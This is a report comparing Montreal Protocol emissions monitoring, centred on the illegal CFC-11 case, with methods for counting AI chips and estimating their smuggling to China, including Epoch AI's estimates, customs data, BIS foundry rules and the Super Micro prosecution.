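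The emissions estimates depend on the gas's lifetime, which nobody knows exactly. With a lifetime of 55 years, emissions in the two years would be about 51,000 and 64,000 tonnes. Each estimate changes by 9,000 tonnes, but the increase between the two years is still 13,000 tonnes. Scientists can therefore be more confident that emissions have risen than about how large they are, provided that the rate of destruction has not changed.

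Checking the reports against the atmosphere also requires knowing what emissions to expect. Old CFCs remain in building insulation, refrigerators and air-conditioning plants, and leak out over decades. Scientists call this stored gas the bank. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* identifies uncertain leak rates and atmospheric lifetimes as the main obstacles to working out how much of a gas's emissions comes from illicit production.

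World totals of this kind also miss most smuggling. A scientific assessment in 2002 found that atmospheric concentrations of most major ozone-depleting gases were consistent with reported production, although the black market was large at the time. One likely reason is that smugglers often diverted gas that factories had legally made and reported. Smuggling a tonne of CFC-12 between countries makes little difference to how much ends up in the air.

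### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 was once commonly used to make insulating foam. After 2010, countries reported almost no production of it, according to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*. Its concentration in the air was already falling, and scientists expected emissions to decline as the gas remaining in old foam and equipment slowly leaked out.

After 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell more slowly. By 2016 the NOAA chemist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues were discussing the slowdown at conferences, still asking whether changes in how air pollutants move or break down could explain it. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen.

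Researchers estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, give or take 3,000. This was about 13,000 tonnes more than before 2012, give or take 5,000. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* gives a lower level for the same years, about 59,000 tonnes, but also a rise of about 13,000. The gap between the higher concentrations in the Northern Hemisphere and those in the Southern Hemisphere had also widened. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so this pointed to a new source in the north.

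It could not identify a country, so scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island, which are close enough to the Asian mainland to pick up pollution before it spreads. The instruments record a steady background level of CFC-11 when the wind brings clean ocean air, and a higher level when it blows from an industrial region. A computer model uses weather records to trace the path of the polluted air. The scientists then look for the pattern of emissions on the ground that best reproduces the measurements.

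Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used atmospheric measurements to trace a rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than before, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, a Dialogue Earth article by members of the team. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions.

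Either a change in the winds or the models' assumptions might have produced a false rise, and a later study of the same two stations checked both possibilities. It found that the stations' sensitivity to emissions from eastern China stayed much the same from 2008 to 2019. Four versions of the calculation pointed to the same rise, whether the starting assumption was that emissions were spread evenly over the land or that they followed the population.

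Measurements of other gases suggested that somebody was making new CFC-11, rather than old foam simply leaking faster. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and often produce CFC-12 alongside it, and some of each escapes. Foam in old buildings would not give off carbon tetrachloride in this way. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reviews the evidence that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were unusually high in eastern China during the same period.

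The air measurements could not identify the factories or industry responsible, but investigators on the ground did. Reports by EIA and the New York Times indicated that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11 years after the ban. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on how to strengthen the treaty, attributes the emissions to illegal production and use in China's polyurethane foam industry. Because the CFC-11 was made and used in the same country, comparing imports with exports could not have exposed it.

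China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings. But it agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* The authorities also found and closed some illegal production sites.

Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014 to 2017 and had returned to their earlier level.

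It is less clear how much of this the scientists caused. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the studies and investigations led to the Chinese crackdown. But emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride in eastern China began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, and the 2018 paper did not come out until May of that year. Some producers may have stopped for other reasons, such as an earlier inspection campaign or a shortage of raw material. The published findings and the crackdown probably made the decline larger and more lasting, since illegal producers now knew that stations in Korea and Japan could detect their emissions.

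Opinions also differ about how quickly the system worked. In an account by CIRES, the University of Colorado research institute where he is a fellow, Montzka called the case a "major test of the Montreal Protocol" that the treaty appeared to have passed. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, a commentary, calls the detection quick. It was quick by the standards of atmospheric science, because a change of a few thousand tonnes a year takes several years to stand out in an atmosphere that already holds millions. A regulator would find it slow, since about five years passed between the start of the rise and the first paper, and another year before scientists could name the region. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* puts unexpected emissions between 2012 and 2019 at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes.

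Much of the illegal gas has not escaped yet. New foam traps most of the CFC-11 that goes into it, so production must have been larger than the rise in emissions. The same essay estimates that illegal production added between 146,000 and 1.32 million tonnes to the bank. The range is wide because atmospheric measurements reveal little about gas still trapped in foam. The Parties' reports cannot narrow it, because no government ever reported the illegal production.

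### Where the monitoring is still weak

The stations in Korea and Japan are sensitive to emissions from only an eastern part of China with about 35 per cent of its population. The rest of the CFC-11 increase may have come from elsewhere in China or from another country. Scientists can make similar regional estimates for western Europe, much of North America and parts of Australia. Coverage is thin or missing across most of Africa, South America, South Asia and the Middle East, where emissions from illegal production would show up only in the world total.

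Atmospheric monitoring cannot detect small breaches anywhere. The uncertainty in the CFC-11 rise was 5,000 tonnes a year, nearly three times what the Indonesian smuggler claimed to import. North Korea's excess consumption of HCFCs in 2024 was less than one ODP-tonne, which no network of stations could detect. For most Parties, then, the only checks are their trading partners' records and their own officials.

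Lawful emissions also make atmospheric measurements harder to interpret. The treaty exempts feedstock on the assumption that little of it escapes, but *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* cites an estimate that between 37,200 and 58,900 tonnes of feedstock chemicals leaked in 2019. A rise in some gas may therefore come from leaks at a legal plant. To separate lawful from unlawful sources, *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* models how much CFC the manufacture of HFCs should generate and compares the result with atmospheric measurements. It infers growth in by-product and feedstock production that countries did not report. Determining whether any of that production broke the treaty's limits would require knowing what happened at each factory.

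The Parties responded to the CFC-11 case mostly with studies. At their 2018 meeting they asked their technology and economics panel to investigate, and its task force reported in September 2019. A workshop in 2023 identified the measures that would help most, including more monitoring stations, stricter reporting, effective licensing systems, and independent checks on importers and exporters. Independent checks would be new, because the Protocol has relied on governments to vouch for their own traders. The Parties' November 2026 agreement in Kigali on sharing emission estimates based on air measurements is voluntary.

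Producer countries and companies had promised to capture and destroy HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC-22 manufacture. But atmospheric measurements put global emissions at about 17,200 tonnes in 2019 and 16,500 in 2020, roughly eight times what scientists had expected.

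## Counting AI chips at the factory and at the border

Governments do not file yearly reports on AI chips with any outside body. Researchers work out the public figures from company accounts, customs records and news reports. They can do this because few companies design advanced AI chips and even fewer can make them.

### Why the factory is a good place to count

The *AI Chip Sales* database, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. The four American companies all rely on Taiwan's TSMC to make their main processors.

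Leading AI chips need three scarce inputs: silicon wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), almost all of which comes from three companies. New capacity takes years to build. The think-tank report *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power. A large new chip producer would be harder to hide than the illegal CFC-11 plants were, because a plant for leading-edge chips costs billions of dollars and needs machines that only a handful of companies sell.

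The supply of scarce inputs also limits how many chips can be made. Most versions of Nvidia's H100 ship with five working stacks of HBM, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, so if Nvidia had bought 5 million stacks for them, it could have sold at most 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset that applies this reasoning to all three inputs. Epoch's researchers estimate how much of each input the leading designers used, then compare the result with analysts' estimates of supply. If the sales figures implied more packaging than TSMC could provide, they would be too high. Because the supply figures are also estimates, the check can expose only large errors.

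### From wafer to server

An H100 begins as an order from Nvidia to TSMC. TSMC prints the design on a silicon wafer, which has room for about 60 of these processors, cuts out the individual pieces, called dies, and packages each one with its memory. Contractors then mount the package on a circuit board, and a server maker typically installs eight of them in one machine. Different companies hold the records at each step:

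| Step | Product | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Dies on a wafer | TSMC and Nvidia |
| Packaging | Die joined to memory | TSMC, Nvidia and the memory supplier |
| Board assembly | Accelerator with a serial number | Nvidia and its contractor |
| Server assembly | Server with its own serial number | The server maker, such as Dell or Super Micro |
| First sale | Server at a customer's site | The seller and the buyer |
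| Resale | The same server elsewhere | Perhaps only the two traders |

Nvidia's records are best for the early steps in a chip's path to the customer. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers made up only about 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Other companies assembled or sold most of the remaining servers, so Nvidia often has to rely on them to learn who the final customer is.

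The number of AI chips shipped depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100, contain two dies in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies. The usual method is to count packages, which gives 3 million.

### Estimating sales from revenue

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch's researchers therefore estimate how many it sold by splitting its computing revenue among the chip models, using company statements about the mix, and dividing each model's share by an estimated average price.

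Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue for the year to January 2025. If 80 per cent of it came from H100s and the similar H200s, at an average price of $28,200, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of these chips. The estimate would be 3.3 million at an average price of $25,000 and 2.6 million at $32,000. Most of the uncertainty is in the price, because Nvidia does not publish what its customers pay.

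Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, not counting sales to China, can be used to test the method. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is only about 2 per cent below Huang's, partly because its overestimate for Hopper, about 8 per cent, offsets some of its underestimate for Blackwell, about 15 per cent.

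The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks. Epoch raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's statements, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. Blackwell is the fairer test. Epoch suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high.

Huang's numbers may not be exact either. He put Hopper sales at 4 million chips and $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's reported revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Huang was probably rounding, and no auditor has published a count.

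Less information is available for other companies. Epoch estimates the number of Google chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and their estimated production cost. For Amazon it relies mainly on the company's disclosure of how many chips of one model it had made, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Most of the 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. These estimates are precise enough to track the industry's growth, but not for a regulator to find a few thousand missing chips.

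### One unit for unlike chips

To add up different chip models, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, much as ozone-depleting potential is used to add up different gases. It divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

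In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By April its estimate was about 20 million. That month Epoch corrected its separate estimates of who owns the chips, which had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice because Oracle's chips were also included in the "other" category.

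The total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives these recent findings:

- The computing power that companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.
- Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s.

Peak computing power across all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that pace the world total would have passed 30 million in the autumn.

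A count in H100-equivalents doesn't show which tasks a chip does well. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and gave it little arithmetic power to stay under the export limits of the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought almost 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 can move data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters when a finished model answers users' requests, and the article argues that it may be better than an H100 for that work.

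Epoch has since built another index, which estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when an AI model works through long tasks. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, rather than 2.6-fold. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, a GB300 (a late Blackwell chip) rates as equal to eight H200s, although its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. When Epoch tested the index with Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted load.

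The ozone treaty can give each gas a fixed weight because it addresses one kind of damage. A chip's value depends on the work it does, and chip designers can adjust their products to score low on whichever measure a regulator picks.

### From world totals to national shares

The Protocol's formula of production plus imports minus exports should work for chips in principle. The nearest attempt to apply it is Epoch's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, by this method, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

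Customs records are a poor source for counting AI chips because no product code is specific to them. Customs services share a set of six-digit codes, and code 854231 covers all processors and controllers, including those in cars and washing machines. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* reports that world imports under this code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's computing revenue more than tripled, from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion. A slump in ordinary chips hid the growth in AI chips. Many AI chips also cross borders under other codes, as circuit boards or inside servers.

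Longer customs codes are more precise, but they differ between countries. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a market report, says that most graphics processors fall under a ten-digit code within 847330, but some countries report only six digits, so the report had to use the broader category.

Chips inside servers are even harder to count. If Malaysia recorded $1 billion of server imports, and all of them were H100 servers at about $35,000 per GPU, it would have received around 29,000 GPUs. If half the money went on ordinary office servers, it would have received about 14,000. An analyst has to guess the mix from prices, weights and company announcements. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) estimates that about $50 billion of net US chip imports do not appear as chips in the trade data because they arrive inside other goods.

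The Protocol's rule of ignoring finished products would misstate where chips end up. If a factory in Mexico puts Taiwanese chips into servers bound for Texas, the chips would count towards Mexico's consumption. A useful national account would have to track the chips inside the servers.

Comparing two countries' trade records can still reveal a problem. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but the records do not show which chips were in the servers. Epoch's estimates of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

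The formula also gives a yearly flow, but AI depends on the stock of working chips. Epoch thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years. A country that imports 10,000 a year would eventually have 30,000 in use if they last three years, or 60,000 if they last six. Epoch does not subtract worn-out chips from its totals, which makes little difference worldwide while sales grow so fast. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6 per cent of all computing power ever sold. The error is larger for a country whose supply has been cut off, because a larger share of its chips is old.

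A national total also doesn't show who uses the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly 1 million of them in data centres abroad. In a calculation like Epoch's, a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia's total.

### A correct count and a false customer

Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips from TSMC since 2020, when the United States tightened its controls on the company. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, and the finding became public in October 2024. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

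TSMC would have known how many dies it had made and shipped, because it charges for them. But it was wrong about who the real customer was, much as a feedstock figure can give the correct tonnage but the wrong use.

In ChinaTalk's interview *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire says that China has illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. Huawei's sales suggest a similar scale. ChinaTalk's supply count lists about 600,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 650,000 of their successor, the 910C, each of which has two dies. That makes about 1.9 million dies, though some came from Chinese factories.

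The count includes all of the chips as "homegrown" computing power, even those with Taiwanese dies. A national account should record those dies as imports, because counting them as Chinese production overstates what China's factories can make.

### Chips made in China

China's own production is harder to measure because its producers do not report to an outside body and many of the chips never cross a border. ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million, and attributes more than three-quarters of it to Huawei. The estimate draws on company reports, share prospectuses and analysts' estimates, and its range does not show whether the chips perform as advertised. Federal Reserve staff treat similar data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates because little information is public.

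IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a million licensed chips, mostly H200s, would give Chinese AI labs about four times the computing power China could produce in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, so this implies production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents that year. That is a lower rate than in ChinaTalk's figures for Huawei alone, which come to about 700,000 over roughly two years. Dies that Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC may explain part of the difference, but neither estimate is precise enough to be sure.

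A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. If it means 8-bit arithmetic, it equals half as many. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million. Nobody outside China can check the government's figure, and it does not separate Chinese chips from foreign ones.

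Chips have no equivalent of air measurements, but one comparison comes close. Nick Corvino, a second ChinaTalk writer, made a separate estimate based on the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but less so than it first appears, because the supply estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million and its author would be surprised if it were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

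### What foundries report to BIS

In January 2025, three months after the Sophgo case became public, BIS wrote a rule to deal with false customers. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips. BIS also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its list of restricted firms.

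A foundry can set the presumption aside if a trusted company designed the chip and attests that it falls below the limits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the foundry could also do so by packaging the chip outside China and attesting that it has few enough transistors. TSMC can readily judge the transistor count because it receives the design, but finding out who is behind the customer is much harder.

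BIS divides trusted designers into two groups. "Approved" designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, appear on a published list. "Authorized" designers are less established companies that meet certain conditions. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), foundries must run extra identity checks on this second group and report to BIS when exporting to them.

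Like Article 7 returns, these reports give a regulator information from the producing side, but they differ in most other ways. Companies file them rather than governments, and TSMC files with an American agency. They do not cover Nvidia, the largest customer for AI chips, and Chinese foundries that supply Huawei have no reason to file. BIS generally has to keep such filings confidential, whereas the Ozone Secretariat publishes national totals and names Parties that exceed their limits. The foundry rule also covers the customer's identity, which Article 7 returns do not. A proper check on Sophgo's ownership and sales might have exposed the company, whereas a complete count of TSMC's output would not have.

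The rule's early effect is unclear. McGuire says that for technical reasons it was not in effect, and that the Commerce Department was not enforcing it, until BIS revived it in November 2026. The new version is stricter. Designers with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries can no longer rely on transistor counts, and Holland & Knight notes that companies in Israel cannot qualify as authorized. Within days, TSMC reportedly held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this.

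Malaysia's planned disclosures may come closer to an Article 7 return. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the government collects the import figures by model and serial number, it could compare them with exporters' records without guessing which chips each server contained.

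## Resale and smuggling of AI chips after the first sale

An AI chip often passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and smugglers take advantage of how few records US officials see of the later sales.

### What counts as diversion

Diversion means transferring a chip to a place or user that its export did not permit, so ordinary resale does not count. A trader in Singapore who buys a hundred servers and sells them to a bank in Japan breaks no rule. The trader would need a licence to sell the same servers to the Tokyo office of a Shenzhen company, because BIS's headquarters test covers the foreign offices of companies based in China. An owner can therefore divert a chip without moving it, by selling it to a buyer that its export did not permit.

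Some AI chips are in China legally. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the United States bars sales of the A100, the H100 and the Blackwell chips to China but reviews sales of the H20, the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case. An H100 in a Shenzhen data centre is therefore good evidence of diversion, but an H200 may have been sold under a licence, and an A100 may have arrived before the controls began.

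Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which is remote access rather than diversion. Tom's Hardware describes a company that brought its data to Malaysia on hard drives and trained a model there on rented servers, which stayed in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China and excludes rented chips.

### From the designer to the last buyer

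Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, or through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to end users. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter must file its details electronically. BIS and US customs can read the filing, which is not public. Private companies hold the invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts that record what happens next. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that BIS require a notice whenever someone re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership, which would give the agency a record of later sales.

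Suppose a server maker ships 50 servers to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which has signed a statement that a local hospital group will use them. The reseller sells them to a second trader, who flies them to Shenzhen. The American export filing still accurately records the first shipment, and the server maker has broken no rule unless it had "knowledge" of the plan. Under BIS's guidance, an exporter that sees warning signs, or "red flags", must ask questions and may not avoid learning the answers. If the payment came from an account in Hong Kong, for example, the server maker should have asked why.

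The reseller and the second trader are themselves liable, because US export rules still apply to the goods after they are resold. But BIS would probably need the Malaysian government's help to trace the servers through the reseller's and trader's records.

Prosecutors in California allege a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reports that ALX Solutions sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, while companies in China and Hong Kong paid for them. The papers for one $28.4 million shipment listed a destination in Singapore, where US officials could not find the supposed recipient.

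Other governments apply their own laws to the same hardware. Reselling controlled chips is legal within China, according to Epoch AI. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, but it prosecutes traders who lie to their suppliers. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Singapore police have charged four people and four companies with fraud over claims that Singapore firms would be the end users of servers from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro.

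Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 for the export, transit and transshipment of advanced US AI chips. On 15 October 2026, its customs officers seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the servers had been declared as electric components, and that officials suspect a syndicate is behind five attempts, including one in June of 72 servers.

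### The Super Micro case

In the largest prosecution so far, the paperwork listed an acceptable buyer in Southeast Asia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and then a director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

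Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and prepare false papers saying it would use them itself. They say the servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors give a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege at least $510 million of servers went to China.

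Super Micro audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. By then, according to the indictment, the defendants had replaced the real machines with thousands of non-working replicas. They reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras filmed them.

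Epoch AI quotes a further allegation that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, an early Blackwell model. Running them would take on the order of 100 megawatts. The defendants would have found a power supply of that size harder to fake than a server.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5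 billion smuggling scheme*). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though it gave few details. The company had also reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no sign of diversion. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was under way during that review.

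### Megaspeed

Less is certain about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's owners and found that some may have ties to China.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the difference, 50,000 chips, as possible diversion. But Megaspeed could have stored those chips, resold them lawfully or kept them at sites Nvidia had not checked. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

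Outlook India summarizes a larger allegation by The Information, a technology news site, that a network linked to Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. That chip count exceeds Megaspeed's reported imports, so either it includes other companies' chips or later shipments, or one of the figures is wrong. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says its investigation of Megaspeed is continuing.

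### Estimating the total

Nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China. Epoch therefore estimated the total separately at each of these points, expecting the two results to agree roughly.

For the supply side, the researchers added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that computing power. The researchers then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Super Micro, they assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers got there. Finally, they raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling.

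The assumed detection rate has the largest effect on the estimated total. Epoch's central assumption is that about 25 per cent of smuggled computing power has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and about 190,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It reasons that catching one repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, but there is no direct measurement of the detection rate for chips.

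Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, based on journalists' and researchers' accounts of the market. It assumed each dealer sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and allowed for larger dealers in the months of 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer.

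Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The results, in H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, are:

| Evidence | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
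| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch combined the diversion and resale estimates by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on the diversion evidence. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both sets of results include a few very large totals that raise the average. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Both estimates rely on press investigations, and the servers that dealers sold in China may include some from the Super Micro scheme. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the combined range.

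CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, front companies set up as cloud providers order in bulk from server makers and pass on part of what they receive. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

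Epoch's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS study, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also starts from the CNAS figure. The agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia has played the problem down, claiming that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. More recently, the security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, a restricted Blackwell model, on China Telecom's network through a monitoring tool that had no password. According to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*, Nvidia disputed that this was significant, saying that tens of millions of its GPUs operate in approved countries.

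There is now evidence of chip smuggling, contrary to the claim that there is none. Before Sun's plea, the owner of Hao Global, a Texas shell company, had admitted to smuggling H100s and H200s by lying on shipping documents. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the local US attorney called his the first conviction in an AI diversion case. According to Epoch's list of cases, 1,776 of his chips are believed to have reached China.

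Nvidia's argument about scale is compatible with Epoch's figures. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents was only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. A quantity that is small relative to Nvidia's sales can still defeat much of the purpose of the controls.

A random sample of sold chips would be better evidence of how much diversion there is than more criminal cases, which reveal little about the smugglers who succeed. Suppose an auditor randomly picked 1,000 serial numbers from the chips that manufacturers had sold to buyers in Southeast Asia, and the owners could not produce 200 of them. About 20 per cent of the chips sold there would then be missing, give or take 2.5 percentage points. If only five were missing, Nvidia's view would look much stronger, at least for that region. Neither Epoch nor CNAS had such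 a sample. Liaw's trial may at least show how many of the servers in the largest case reached China.

### The gap in the Malaysian trade figures

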